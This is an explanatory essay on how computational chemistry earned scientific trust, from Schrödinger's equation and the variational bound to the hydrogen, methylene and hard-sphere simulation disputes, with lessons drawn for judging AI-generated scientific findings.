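# How computational chemistry earned scientific trust and what that suggests for AI-generated findings

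## What it takes to trust a calculation no one can check by hand

Computational chemistry is the study of molecules and materials by calculation instead of by experiment. Its theory dates from 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons, and 1927, when Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind. Chemists now calculate the shapes of molecules, the heat a reaction gives off, the colours a dye absorbs and how a drug sits in a protein. A routine calculation takes billions of arithmetical steps, which hardly anyone could repeat by hand, so chemists have long had to decide whether to believe numbers whose derivation nobody has read.

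Artificial intelligence raises the same problem in more fields. AI systems now propose molecular structures, new materials and mathematical proofs, often by routes that their users cannot follow. An AI-generated finding is a scientific claim whose main argument, prediction or design came from such a system. Chemistry is a useful precedent because chemists have spent nearly a century learning which calculations to trust when they cannot check them by hand, and some of their mistakes are instructive.

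### The law and its consequences

For a molecule in a steady state, Schrödinger's equation is Ĥψ = Eψ. The wave function ψ assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons, and the square of that number gives the probability of finding them in that arrangement. E is the total energy. The Hamiltonian, Ĥ, is a mathematical operation that adds up the energy from the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei, their repulsion from one another and the repulsion between the nuclei.

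The equation's only inputs specific to a molecule are the charges and positions of its nuclei and the number of its electrons. Solving the equation for one arrangement of the nuclei gives an energy, and solving it for many arrangements gives a landscape of energies. The lowest valley gives the molecule's structure, the steepness of the valley walls gives the frequencies at which it vibrates, and the height of the passes between valleys largely determines how fast one substance turns into another. The wave function gives many of the molecule's other properties, such as how it responds to light or to a magnetic field.

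The repulsion between electrons makes the calculation hard. For two electrons it has the form 1/r₁₂, where r₁₂ is the distance between them. Because it depends on both positions, the problem does not split into a separate problem for each electron. An exact formula exists for the hydrogen atom, which has one electron, but no closed formula exists for helium, which has two, although numerical methods can compute its energy to many digits. Brute-force calculation soon fails for anything larger. A water molecule has ten electrons and therefore thirty electron coordinates, so a table of its wave function with only ten points along each coordinate would need 10³⁰ entries.

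Physicists saw this early. In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were now completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". Dirac's next sentence, which people quote less often, asked for approximate practical methods that would explain complex systems "without too much computation". Chemists had the law decades before they had the machines to draw out its consequences. (Dirac also thought that relativity would not matter for ordinary chemistry. For heavy elements that turned out to be wrong, so even the starting equation has a limited range.)

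### What each approximation leaves out

Every practical method leaves something out to avoid treating the repulsion between electrons exactly, and a reader who knows what is missing can often guess where the method will fail.

The Hartree–Fock method, which dates from 1928 to 1930, treats each electron as moving in the average field of all the others. The calculation starts from a guess at the orbitals (wave functions for single electrons), works out the average field they produce, solves for new orbitals in that field, and repeats until the orbitals stop changing. The method omits electron correlation, the way electrons avoid one another from moment to moment and not just on average. For a neon atom, Hartree–Fock recovers more than 99 percent of the total energy, but the remainder is about 245 kilocalories per mole. Chemists usually want energy differences to within about 1 kilocalorie per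 mole, a target they call chemical accuracy. Much of the error cancels when chemists subtract the energy of the starting materials from that of the products, but the part that remains is often far larger than this target.

Orbitals also need a mathematical form, and most programs build them from a basis set, a finite stock of simple functions centred on the atoms. A small basis set cannot reproduce every orbital shape. A larger one comes closer but takes more computation. In Hartree–Fock, the variational bound guarantees that the approximate energy never falls below the true one, so the energy approaches its limit from above as the basis set grows.

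Coupled cluster theory adds the electron correlation that Hartree–Fock leaves out. It starts from the Hartree–Fock wave function and mixes in arrangements in which one or more electrons have jumped to orbitals that were empty. Including every possible jump would give the exact answer within the basis set, but it would take an infeasible amount of computing, so chemists include only some of them. The version they most often treat as the standard, CCSD(T), handles jumps by one or two electrons in full and estimates the effect of three-electron jumps. It omits most of the effect of larger jumps, and it becomes unreliable where Hartree–Fock is a poor starting point, as with a half-broken bond. The computing it requires grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the computing by 128.

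Density functional theory instead calculates a molecule's energy from its electron density. In the 1960s, Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham showed that the lowest energy depends only on this density, which is a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are. Nobody knows the full formula, though. The part that covers correlation and a related quantum effect called exchange has to be approximated. Each density functional approximates that part differently, so functionals vary in what they leave out. Many of the popular early ones missed the weak long-range attraction that holds layers of graphite together. Unlike coupled cluster theory, density functional theory also has no step-by-step way to approach the exact answer.

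For proteins and liquids, chemists often leave electrons out of the calculation. They use a force field, which treats atoms as charged balls joined by springs, with constants fitted to experiments or to better calculations. An ordinary force field cannot describe bonds breaking, and most versions also ignore the way charge shifts as molecules approach each other. Molecular dynamics then moves the atoms by Newton's laws in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so one microsecond of simulated time takes about a billion steps. It usually omits the quantum behaviour of the nuclei, and it misses any process that takes longer than the simulated time.

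How much these omissions matter depends on the question. In the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *100 years of quantum chemistry*, the theoretical chemist Frank Neese recalls that in 2013 it became possible to treat an entire protein with quantum chemical methods, but that this "did not teach us anything new about the protein itself". Neese regards the Schrödinger equation for large molecules as solved to a good approximation. The surrounding solvent, the entropy and the many shapes a flexible molecule can take are often harder to model than the energy of the electrons, and a very accurate energy for a single fixed shape in a vacuum does not account for them.

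### Right equations, solved right

A calculated number can be wrong because someone solved the equations badly, or because the equations leave out something that matters. Engineers call the check for the first problem verification and the check for the second validation. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) repeats the slogan that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Verification has to come first, since a match with experiment means little if the program has a bug. Validation always refers to a particular model and intended use.

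The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) divides verification into code verification, which checks whether the program carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification, which checks whether the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations. The output can be compared with an exact solution where one exists, but people mostly run simulations where none does, so they refine the numerical grid and check whether the answer converges. Quantum chemists enlarge the basis set for the same purpose. Validation mainly means comparing results with observations, which tend to be scarce where a simulation would be most useful.

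The fluorine molecule, F₂, shows that a calculation can pass verification and still fail validation. A chemist can run a Hartree–Fock calculation, enlarge the basis set until the energy stops changing, and get the same result from a second program. These checks verify the calculation, but the result puts F₂ roughly 30 kilocalories per mole *above* two separate fluorine atoms, which means that the molecule should fall apart. Real fluorine molecules lie about 38 kilocalories per mole below the separate atoms, so the method fails validation for this bond energy. The error arises because Hartree–Fock leaves out electron correlation, and checking the code more carefully would not have revealed it.

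Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction could be, given the uncertainty in its inputs and method. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes an example from outside chemistry. Peter Coveney of University College London and colleagues examined CovidSim, the epidemic model that helped to shape British policy in 2020. They counted 940 parameters, picked out 60 that looked important and found that 19 of those dominated the predictions. They then gave each uncertain input a range of plausible values and ran the model thousands of times with different combinations. The predictions were as much as three times as uncertain as the inputs. For one scenario, the average death toll across all the runs was nearly twice the figure that the influential published report had taken from a single run.

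An error bar covers only the doubts that went into it. For fluorine, one could vary the basis set and the numerical settings and report an uncertainty of a fraction of a kilocalorie, around an answer that is wrong by more than 60. (Whether stated confidence matches how often predictions turn out right is a further question, called calibration.)

Verification and validation are also harder to separate than the slogan suggests. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, points out that modellers often choose equations that are practical to solve, and sometimes choose them so that errors in the model cancel errors in the numerical method. In a case familiar to chemists, a modest basis set and a crude treatment of correlation can err in opposite directions and give a result near the experimental value, so that improving only one of them makes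 the result worse. Agreement with experiment then arguably validates only the combination, and only for molecules like those already tried. Coveney and Highfield (2020), in *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)*, still regard the three checks as essential, and find computer modelling most powerful in fields that are relatively simple and firmly grounded in theory. That description fits small molecules in a gas but not a drug in a living cell.

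### Two ways to be opaque

Nobody can read the whole calculation through, but none of these checks requires it. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of those things, given the kind of creature they are. Most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings. Humphreys dates this change to the 1940s, when electronic computers first made parts of the path from a theory to its application completely inaccessible to people.

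A long calculation is hard to check mostly because of its length. A molecular dynamics run can have a billion steps. A programmer wrote the rule for each step, and a student could check any one of them with a pocket calculator, but no person can go through them all. The quantities involved are positions, velocities and forces, and even a fitted constant in a force field usually represents something, such as the stiffness of a bond. A subtler difficulty is that modellers do not always know which features of a large model account for its successes.

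A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that reduce the error on known examples. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the transparent training procedure, which students in a first course can program themselves, from the opaque trained network. The length of the calculation is no longer the main obstacle. A small network with five hidden layers of 300 units has 360,000 weights between those layers. A person who spent ten seconds on each multiplication could work through them in about a thousand hours and get the same output, but would understand no better why the network produced it.

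People design a neural network's hardware and architecture, but the machine constructs the internal representations, which need not correspond to any concept a scientist uses. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports that Humphreys later called this lack of translation representational opacity. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, adds that it is unclear whether single parameters in such a network represent anything. The practical danger is that a network may rely on a shortcut. Ratti's example is a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using a non-medical mark that happens to be encoded in the picture. Such a network can still have an excellent score on the test images.

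The contrast with trained networks is one of degree, since some density functionals also contain dozens of fitted numbers with little individual meaning. Ratti also thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about how much control scientists lose. Still, a chemist who distrusts a Hartree–Fock result can identify the physics the method leaves out and add it, while doubts about a trained network's result often can't be traced to a specific omission.

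### What can check an AI-generated finding

If we can learn little by inspecting the inside of a neural network, we have to check its claims another way, and the available checks depend on the kind of claim.

For some findings, a computer can check step by step that a proof follows from stated axioms. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language built for such checking.

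Others can be checked by experiment. AlphaFold 3, another DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, and laboratories can measure many of these structures with X-rays or electron microscopes. Rathkopf notes that the system has sometimes generated detailed structure where none exists, a kind of error that measurement can expose.

For some findings, neither check is currently available. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio dishes around the world to observe black holes, and its data are so sparse that many very different images fit them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines proposals to use machine learning to reconstruct the images or analyse the sources. Suppose a network trained on simulations estimates how fast the black hole at the centre of our galaxy spins. Astronomers cannot prove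 the answer mathematically or reach the black hole to test it. They can compare the answer with those of other methods applied to the same observations, but the simulations of this source are also opaque, and a network trained on them would inherit their errors.

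## How calculations on hydrogen and methylene corrected experiments, 1927–1977

Theorists disputed laboratory measurements long before they had good grounds to. In 1913 Niels Bohr extended a new model of the hydrogen atom to the hydrogen molecule, H₂, and calculated that splitting it into two atoms should take about 60 kilocalories per mole. Irving Langmuir had measured more than twice as much. *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen* (Doran, Roth and colleagues, 2026) quotes Bohr's response that the accuracy of such an indirect measurement was hard to estimate. The correct value is about 103, so Langmuir's figure was about 28 kilocalories too high and Bohr's was 43 too low.

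This quantity, the dissociation energy, became a standard test of molecular theory because H₂ has only two nuclei and two electrons, and people can both calculate and measure this energy very precisely. Spectroscopists quote it in electronvolts (1 eV is about 23 kilocalories per mole) or in wavenumbers, written cm⁻¹ (350 cm⁻¹ is about 1 kilocalorie per mole).

### From 3.2 electronvolts towards 4.7

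Heitler and London began with two separate hydrogen atoms, a and b, and wrote the wave function of the pair as

ψ = a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1)

where a(1) stands for electron 1 in the orbital of atom a. The second term swaps the electrons, because nothing distinguishes one electron from another. Without it the atoms hardly attract each other, and with it they form a bond. Doran and colleagues put the dissociation energy in Heitler and London's own paper at about 2.2 electronvolts. Yoshikatsu Sugiura soon worked out an integral that the pair had only estimated, which raised the figure to 3.2. Spectroscopists had measured about 4.4, so the theory explained why the bond exists but missed more than a quarter of its strength.

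Over the next few years theorists made the wave function more flexible. In 1928 S. C. Wang varied the size of the orbitals to find the lowest energy. Rosen (1931), in *The Normal State of the Hydrogen Molecule*, also let each atom's electron cloud bulge towards the other atom. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge included the distance between the two electrons directly in the wave function, to account for how the electrons keep apart as they move. With 13 terms they calculated 4.454 ± 0.013 electronvolts, against a measured 4.46 ± 0.04, according to Puchalski, Moszyński and Komasa (2023), in *From the Kołos-Wolniewicz calculations to the quantum-electrodynamic treatment of the hydrogen molecule*.

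The table gives the dissociation energy from each calculation with the nuclei held still. These values are about 0.27 electronvolts higher than those for a real molecule, which vibrates even in its lowest energy state and so needs less energy to break apart.

| Year | Calculation | Dissociation energy, nuclei held still (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Heitler and London, with Sugiura's integral | 3.2 |
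| 1928 | Wang | 3.76 |
| 1931 | Rosen | 4.02 |
| 1933 | James and Coolidge | 4.72 |
| 1960 | Kołos and Roothaan | 4.747 |
| 2008 | Cencek and Szalewicz | 4.748 |

### Why the calculated value is a lower limit

The values climb towards the answer from below, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose the exact states of the molecule have energies E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, with E₀ the lowest. Any trial wave function, however crude, is a mixture of the exact ones in proportions p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Its average energy is

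E(trial) = p₀E₀ + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + …

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number that goes into it, so E(trial) is never below E₀. This is the variational bound.

The dissociation energy is D = E(atoms) − E(molecule). For hydrogen, the exact formula for a single atom gives E(atoms). The bound means that the calculated E(molecule) is never below the true value, so the calculated D is a lower limit on the true D. Theorists can therefore compare two wave functions without experimental data, since the larger D must be closer to the true value.

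It makes no difference where the trial wave function came from. A theorist may simply guess it, and the bound holds as long as someone works out the average energy correctly, much as a checked proof holds whoever wrote it. (A rigorous mathematical proof that H₂ is stable came only from a collaboration that began in the early 1990s. Richard (2026), in *Stability of the Hydrogen Molecule and Related Issues*, remembers experimental colleagues remarking that they were relieved to hear it.)

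Rosen wrote that with the variational method "one has the comforting assurance that one cannot go astray". Other methods of the time had no such guarantee. Perturbation theory, for example, starts from a simple approximation and adds successive corrections. Robert Eisenschitz and London took it one step beyond the original treatment of hydrogen and got 9.5 electronvolts, more than twice the measured value.

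That assurance doesn't extend to the wave function. If a trial wave function differs from the true one by a small amount δ, the error in the energy is proportional to δ², so a mediocre wave function can give a good energy. Rosen therefore warned against reading physical meaning into every feature of the wave function. The limit on D also holds only if the energy of the separate atoms is exact. Nobody has an exact formula for the fluorine atom, so a chemist subtracts one overestimate from another, and the difference can be too high or too low. This is why Hartree–Fock can predict that F₂ falls apart, even though none of the total energies it gives are below the true values.

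### A gap of four wavenumbers

In 1960 Włodzimierz Kołos and Clemens Roothaan used a US Air Force computer to calculate a dissociation energy of 38,286.9 cm⁻¹ for hydrogen with its nuclei held still. At almost the same time, Gerhard Herzberg and A. Monfils in Ottawa recorded hydrogen's ultraviolet absorption and looked for the point where separate spectral lines give way to continuous absorption, which shows that the molecule is breaking apart. From this they extrapolated a value of 38,287.0 ± 0.8 cm⁻¹ for hydrogen with its nuclei held still. The close agreement was a coincidence. The best modern wave functions give about 38,293 cm⁻¹, so both figures were roughly 6 cm⁻¹ too low.

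Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz then improved the wave function, added corrections for nuclear motion and relativity, and calculated a dissociation energy of 36,117.4 cm⁻¹. Herzberg and Monfils had measured 36,113.0 ± 0.3 cm⁻¹ (some accounts give 36,113.6). The gap of about 4 cm⁻¹ is roughly 0.01 kilocalories per mole, a hundredth of chemical accuracy and too small to matter in practical chemistry. But it was more than ten times the stated experimental error. A flawed wave function should have given a dissociation energy below the true one, yet the calculated value was above the measurement, and a better wave function could only have raised it further.

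The remaining possible causes were the measurement, the arithmetic, and physics outside the Schrödinger equation. The bound applies only to the energy of the Schrödinger equation, and a correction added afterwards can have either sign. Based on the figures that Puchalski and colleagues collect, relativity lowers the dissociation energy by about 0.5 cm⁻¹, and Kołos and Wolniewicz had already included this. They had not included quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how charged particles interact with light, which lowers the energy by about another 0.2 cm⁻¹. They had also assumed that the electrons adjust instantly to the moving nuclei, but dropping that assumption raises the dissociation energy and widens the gap. None of these effects could account for the 4 cm⁻¹ discrepancy.

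The bound also assumes correct arithmetic, which was easier to doubt, because the calculation involved a great many integrals on a machine that carried about eight significant figures. Kołos and Wolniewicz (1965), in *Potential-Energy Curves for the X 1Σg+, b3Σu+, and C 1Πu States*, describe how they checked a new program. They worked through many of its steps by hand and ran it on a special case that their older program could also handle, and the two programs agreed. They then recalculated some of the intermediate numbers by a different mathematical route, and in the tests they report, the results never differed by more than 2 in the eighth figure. Rounding also affected the eighth figure of the total energy, but one unit there is only about 0.02 cm⁻¹. Finally, they repeated the whole calculation in double precision, which carries about twice as many figures, and in 1968 they reported that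 the disagreement with experiment remained.

Herzberg repeated the measurement with a 10.5-metre spectrograph in place of the earlier 3-metre one. The new value, published in 1970, was consistent with the theory, and William Stwalley independently reached the same conclusion. The dissociation energy is now known to be 36,118.07 cm⁻¹, so the earlier measurement was wrong by about fifteen times its stated uncertainty.

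The calculation could not have settled the matter alone, because a subtle bug or an unknown physical effect could have produced the same gap. But the bound ruled out a poor wave function as the explanation, and the checks on the program made a bug less likely. Together, they made a new measurement clearly worthwhile.

### When the theory was wrong

Forty years later, the calculation was the one that needed correcting. In 2009, the calculated dissociation energy of hydrogen, 36,118.0695 ± 0.0010 cm⁻¹, agreed with the measured value of 36,118.0696 ± 0.0004 cm⁻¹. Theorists then refined their corrections, which changed the calculated value. Hölsch, Beyer and colleagues acknowledge in *Benchmarking theory with an improved measurement of the ionization and dissociation energies* (2019) that the earlier agreement was accidental.

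In 2018 a team in Amsterdam and Zurich published a measurement of the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule. It was more than ten times as precise as earlier ones and clearly disagreed with the latest calculation. The team found this energy indirectly, by measuring the energy needed to remove one electron from the molecule and combining it with the known energies for splitting the remaining ion and for putting the electron back. In *Measured Dissociation Energy Doesn't Match Theory*, Pickett mentions a fifth force of nature as one of the more exotic explanations for the disagreement.

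The true cause was more mundane, and *Relativistic corrections for the ground electronic state of molecular hydrogen* (2017) had already pointed to it. The recoil of the nuclei slightly changes the relativistic correction, and nobody had calculated this effect in full. Theorists had allowed for it by scaling down the ordinary relativistic correction, which is anomalously small in H₂, so their allowance was too small. *Nonadiabatic relativistic correction in H2, D2, and HD* (2018) calculated the effect and found it to be about ten times larger than expected. *Nonadiabatic QED Correction to the Dissociation Energy of the Hydrogen Molecule* (2018) reduced the theoretical uncertainty to 0.000026 cm⁻¹, and the 2019 measurement by Hölsch and colleagues agreed within that margin. The theorists' mistake was in a correction that the variational bound does not cover, and they had underestimated their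 uncertainty.

Theory and experiment still disagree, but by amounts too small to matter in ordinary chemistry. Puchalski and colleagues cannot explain why several laboratories agree with one another on a spectral line of HD, hydrogen with one atom replaced by deuterium, but differ from theory by about 0.00006 cm⁻¹. Theorists are still adding terms to the calculations, and *Electron-nucleus Araki-Sucher correction in the hydrogen molecule isotopologues* (2025) deals with another small effect from quantum electrodynamics. In October 2026 Doran and colleagues reported a measured dissociation energy for H₂ of 36,118.0696646 ± 0.0000058 cm⁻¹, with an uncertainty less than a fifth of that of the best calculations. The value calculated in 2019 differs from this measurement by about 0.00003 cm⁻¹, slightly more than the calculation's stated error.

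### The shape of methylene

Hydrogen is a special case, and most chemists cared more about molecules containing carbon. Methylene, CH₂, is about the simplest of these that posed a real puzzle. It is hard to measure because it reacts so quickly, and with eight electrons, it was too complex to calculate as precisely as hydrogen. In its lowest-energy state, the triplet, two electrons on the carbon atom have parallel spins. In the singlet state, which is slightly higher in energy, all the spins are paired.

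Chemists wanted to know whether the triplet is straight, with an angle of 180 degrees between the two carbon–hydrogen bonds, or bent. In 1960 J. M. Foster and S. F. Boys calculated an angle of 129 degrees. Herzberg, who would win the 1971 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had concluded from the molecule's ultraviolet spectrum that it was straight. Most people accepted his conclusion. Jónsson (2008), in *Electron Wavefunctions*, recalls that some cited the calculated bent structure as a clear sign of how hard it was to do such calculations accurately enough.

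In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer repeated the calculation with a much better wave function and found an angle of about 135 degrees. Soon afterward, experiments detected the magnetism of the two unpaired electrons in methylene trapped in a frozen solid, and the results also pointed to a strongly bent molecule. Herzberg then reexamined the old spectra and revised the angle to about 136 degrees. *Ab initio post-HF CCSD(T) Calculations for Triplet and Singlet Methylene* (Neugebauer and Häfelinger, 2005) gives the later refined experimental value as 133.93 degrees, which differs from Foster and Boys's result by about 5 degrees and from the linear structure by about 46.

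Herzberg's spectra were sound, but he had inferred the wrong shape from the lines. Re-examination showed that the same lines were compatible with a bent molecule. Experiments on small, short-lived molecules usually involve a long inference of this kind, and a calculation can give reason to doubt the inference even when the data are correct.

The theoretical case was much weaker than the one for hydrogen, though. The variational bound means that the calculated energies of the bent and linear molecules are both overestimates, but it doesn't determine which has the larger error. The difference between the two energies is also small. In Neugebauer and Häfelinger's calculations, straightening the molecule takes about 5.6 kilocalories per mole, out of a total energy of roughly 24,500. Comparing the two energies therefore relies on their errors being nearly equal, so that they cancel. The main evidence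 that they did cancel, which is persuasive but not a guarantee, was that calculations still gave a bent molecule as people used larger basis sets and treated electron correlation more fully.

### The dispute over the singlet

The argument then moved to the energy gap between methylene's triplet and singlet states. Experiments had given values from 2 to 20 kilocalories per mole. Early calculations gave 11.5, which many scientists did not take seriously, according to Jónsson. In 1976 a group led by Carl Lineberger used a laser to knock electrons off negatively charged methylene ions and measured the electrons' energies. The result seemed to put the gap at almost 20.

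Theorists objected in 1977, suggesting that some of the ions were already vibrating when the laser hit them. Electrons from those ions would carry away extra energy, making the triplet look lower than it is and the gap look too wide. Other kinds of experiment and a new look at the ion spectrum confirmed this in the early 1980s. *The methylene saga continues* (Furtenbacher, Czakó and colleagues, 2005) gives the accepted gap as 3,147 ± 5 cm⁻¹, or 9.0 kilocalories per mole.

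The theorists were right that neither 2 nor 20 could be correct. But 11.5 is still 2.5 kilocalories too high, which is well outside chemical accuracy, and simpler calculations did far worse. Hartree–Fock keeps electrons with parallel spins apart, but it leaves out the correlation that keeps electrons with opposite spins apart. The singlet has more pairs of opposite spin, so this omission raises its calculated energy more than the triplet's and exaggerates the gap. The Hartree–Fock value would therefore have favored the wrong experiment, the one that gave 20.

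Furtenbacher and colleagues describe a later, less well-known case. Spectroscopists had adjusted a calculated energy landscape for triplet methylene until it reproduced the measured spectral lines very closely. Nobody had measured the two vibrations in which the carbon–hydrogen bonds stretch, so people took their frequencies from the adjusted landscape. A new calculation without such adjustment gave frequencies about 40 cm⁻¹ higher. The singlet–triplet gap provides a test. An accurate calculation with the nuclei held still gives a gap of 3,262 cm⁻¹. Adding the effect of vibration lowers this to about 3,186 with the adjusted landscape and about 3,137 with the new calculation. The second is closer to the measured 3,147, so the adjusted landscape was less accurate than pure theory for the vibrations nobody had measured.

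### Schaefer's three roles for theory

In a 1986 article in *Science*, Schaefer treated methylene as a model for the whole field and described three roles for calculation. It can precede experiment, as when Foster and Boys predicted a bent molecule before anyone had measured the angle reliably. It can overturn an experiment, usually by showing that people had misread sound data, as happened with the linear structure and again with the ion spectrum. Or theorists and experimenters can work together on something neither could manage alone, as they did with methylene's infrared spectrum. Calculations guided the search for the lines, and the measured lines then helped to correct the calculated energy landscape. This kind of work produced the refined angle of 133.93 degrees.

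Predictions made before the experiment are the most impressive of these, because nobody can have adjusted the calculation to fit a result that does not yet exist. In 2010 Xue Zhang, David Hrovat and Weston Borden predicted that semibullvalene, a small cage of eight carbon atoms, would quickly rearrange its bonds into a mirror image of itself even near absolute zero. At that temperature the molecule should have far too little energy to get over the barrier between the two forms, but their calculations indicated that the carbon atoms would tunnel through it, a quantum effect that chemists associate mostly with much lighter particles. In 2017 Tim Schleif and colleagues reported experimental evidence of this tunnelling in a close relative of the molecule, which they had labelled with deuterium to tell the two forms apart.

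### What small molecules can show about larger ones

There is a good argument that these successes extend to other molecules. The Schrödinger equation has no constants fitted to hydrogen or methylene, and the same equation governs caffeine. A match to many digits on H₂ is therefore evidence about the equation itself, and so about every molecule made of light atoms. A match from a rule fitted to a few molecules would not be evidence of this kind.

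For larger molecules such as caffeine, chemists use approximations that need less computation than the method Kołos and Wolniewicz used for hydrogen. Wave functions that contain the distances between electrons lead to very difficult integrals even for two electrons, and modern calculations on H₂ use thousands of terms. The hydrogen result is no evidence that the approximations are accurate. The most common ones also lack the variational bound, so CCSD(T) and approximate density functionals can give an energy below the true one. Even where the bound holds for each energy, it does not hold for the differences between energies, which are what chemists mostly want.

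Two successes are also limited evidence, because a method that was right only half the time would still get both molecules right one time in four. Hydrogen and methylene are famous because the theorists were right, and a list of celebrated predictions leaves out the ones that failed. In a less famous result from their 1965 paper, Kołos and Wolniewicz calculated an energy for one excited state of hydrogen that disagreed with experiment, and they wrote that the reason was unclear.

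The methylene case gave chemists reason to take a careful calculation seriously even when it contradicted a spectroscopist of Herzberg's standing. But they could not estimate from one molecule how often a given method would be wrong about others, or by how much. They needed to run the method on test sets and count its failures as well as its successes.

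## Simulated liquids and disputes between programs, 1953–2018

A molecule in its lowest energy state has a definite energy, which a chemist can try to calculate. The pressure and density of a glass of water are harder to calculate because they are averages over the huge number of arrangements its molecules pass through. Even with a perfect energy for every arrangement, a chemist would still have to work out the average. In the 1950s, physicists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which had some of the fastest computers of the time, developed two ways to do this.

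### Monte Carlo and molecular dynamics

At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E turns up with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Placing the molecules at random would waste almost all the computing, because in a dense liquid nearly every random arrangement has molecules overlapping, and such arrangements hardly ever occur. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues at Los Alamos published a way round this, a form of the Monte Carlo method:

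1. Start from any possible arrangement, choose a molecule and shift it slightly in a random direction.
2. Calculate the change in energy, ΔE.
3. If the energy has not risen, keep the new arrangement. If it has risen, keep the new arrangement with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise put the molecule back.
4. Add the current arrangement to the average, even if it is the old one again, and return to the first step.

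To see why this works, suppose arrangement B has higher energy than arrangement A. The program accepts every proposed move from B to A, but only a fraction e^(−(E(B) − E(A))/kT) of proposed moves from A to B. Over a long run, the moves in the two directions balance. If the program spends a share p(A) of its time in A and p(B) in B, then p(A) × e^(−(E(B) − E(A))/kT) = p(B), so the two probabilities have the correct ratio.

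Berni Alder and Tom Wainwright, at the Livermore laboratory in California, developed molecular dynamics, which follows the motion itself. They began with hard spheres, which behave like billiard balls: they exert no force until they touch, and they cannot overlap. The program moves every sphere in a straight line until two of them collide, works out the new velocities of those two, and goes on to the next collision. (Real atoms exert forces at a distance, which is why simulations of them need femtosecond steps instead.)

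Neither method has anything like the variational bound. Kołos and Wolniewicz knew that an imperfect wave function could only make their calculated dissociation energy for hydrogen too low. A simulated pressure is an average over a sample of arrangements, and an unrepresentative sample can make it too high or too low. When two simulations of the same liquid disagree, we can't tell from the results alone which is closer to the truth.

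### Do hard spheres freeze?

The two methods soon gave conflicting results on whether hard spheres freeze into a crystal when squeezed. Ordinary liquids seem to freeze because their molecules attract one another, but hard spheres do not. John Kirkwood had predicted around 1940 that hard spheres would freeze anyway, but his prediction depended on an approximation that nobody could justify rigorously. Mayer, in *The Varenna Conference on Simple Liquids* (1958), gives the opposing argument that if the spheres have even slightly more room than the tightest packing allows, whole layers can slide past one another without requiring any energy, so a crystal should lose its order at once.

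The first Monte Carlo results, which Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth published in 1954, showed no sign of freezing. Alder suspected that the method was at fault and developed molecular dynamics partly to settle the question. According to Battimelli (2020), Alder and Wainwright reported at a meeting at the Stevens Institute in New Jersey in January 1957 that systems of 256 and 500 spheres did freeze. The physicist George Uhlenbeck asked for a show of hands there on whether the transition existed. The voters included several Nobel laureates, according to *Pathways to self-organization* (2016). Hoover and Hoover (2020), in *From Hard Spheres and Cubes to Nonequilibrium Maps*, quote Uhlenbeck announcing the result as "Even, again!" The "again" referred to a vote in Seattle the previous autumn. Joel Lebowitz's memoir, *A Life in Statistical Mechanics* (2017), recalls an even split in Seattle but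 dates it to 1957.

The doubters had some reason for caution. *Phase Transition for a Hard Sphere System* (Alder and Wainwright, August 1957) left out the results for 256 and 500 spheres because the statistics were inadequate, and relied on systems of 32 and 108 spheres. At certain densities these small systems could exist in either a crystal-like state, where neighbours hemmed in each sphere, or a fluid-like state, where spheres could change places. The pressures of the two states were quite different. A system would stay in the crystal-like state for a long time and then suddenly jump to the fluid-like one.

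The waiting times were long and erratic. With 32 spheres at 1.55 times the tightest possible volume, the first jump came after 25,000 collisions. At 1.54 it took only 400, and at 1.525 it took 95,000. Alder and Wainwright first used a UNIVAC computer, which handled about 300 collisions an hour and would have taken 13 days to reach 95,000. An IBM 704 could do the same number in about 14 hours.

Slow jumps also explained the earlier Monte Carlo result. Wood and Jacobson (1957), in *Preliminary Results from a Recalculation of the Monte Carlo Equation of State*, repeated the work at Los Alamos because it disagreed with molecular dynamics, and they found the same two states. The Rosenbluths' runs had been too short to reveal them, and the Rosenbluths had made this worse by concentrating on 256 spheres, which need more computing. Even in the new calculations, 10 to 30 hours on the computer might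 include no jumps at all and never more than about three. (The theorist Chandler (2016), in *From fifty years ago, the birth of modern liquid-state science*, blames the mismatch on the molecular dynamics instead, but Wood and Jacobson plainly put the error in the earlier Monte Carlo work.)

### What changed minds

In a report on a conference in September 1957, Mayer already treated the agreement between Wood's and Alder's results as evidence for the transition. Mayer wrote that people had been able to discount Kirkwood's prediction because of its approximation, but that Wood and Alder had now found the transition "by two rather independent methods". Mayer still doubted that the dense state could have much long-range order and thought it must resemble a liquid, but it is a crystal.

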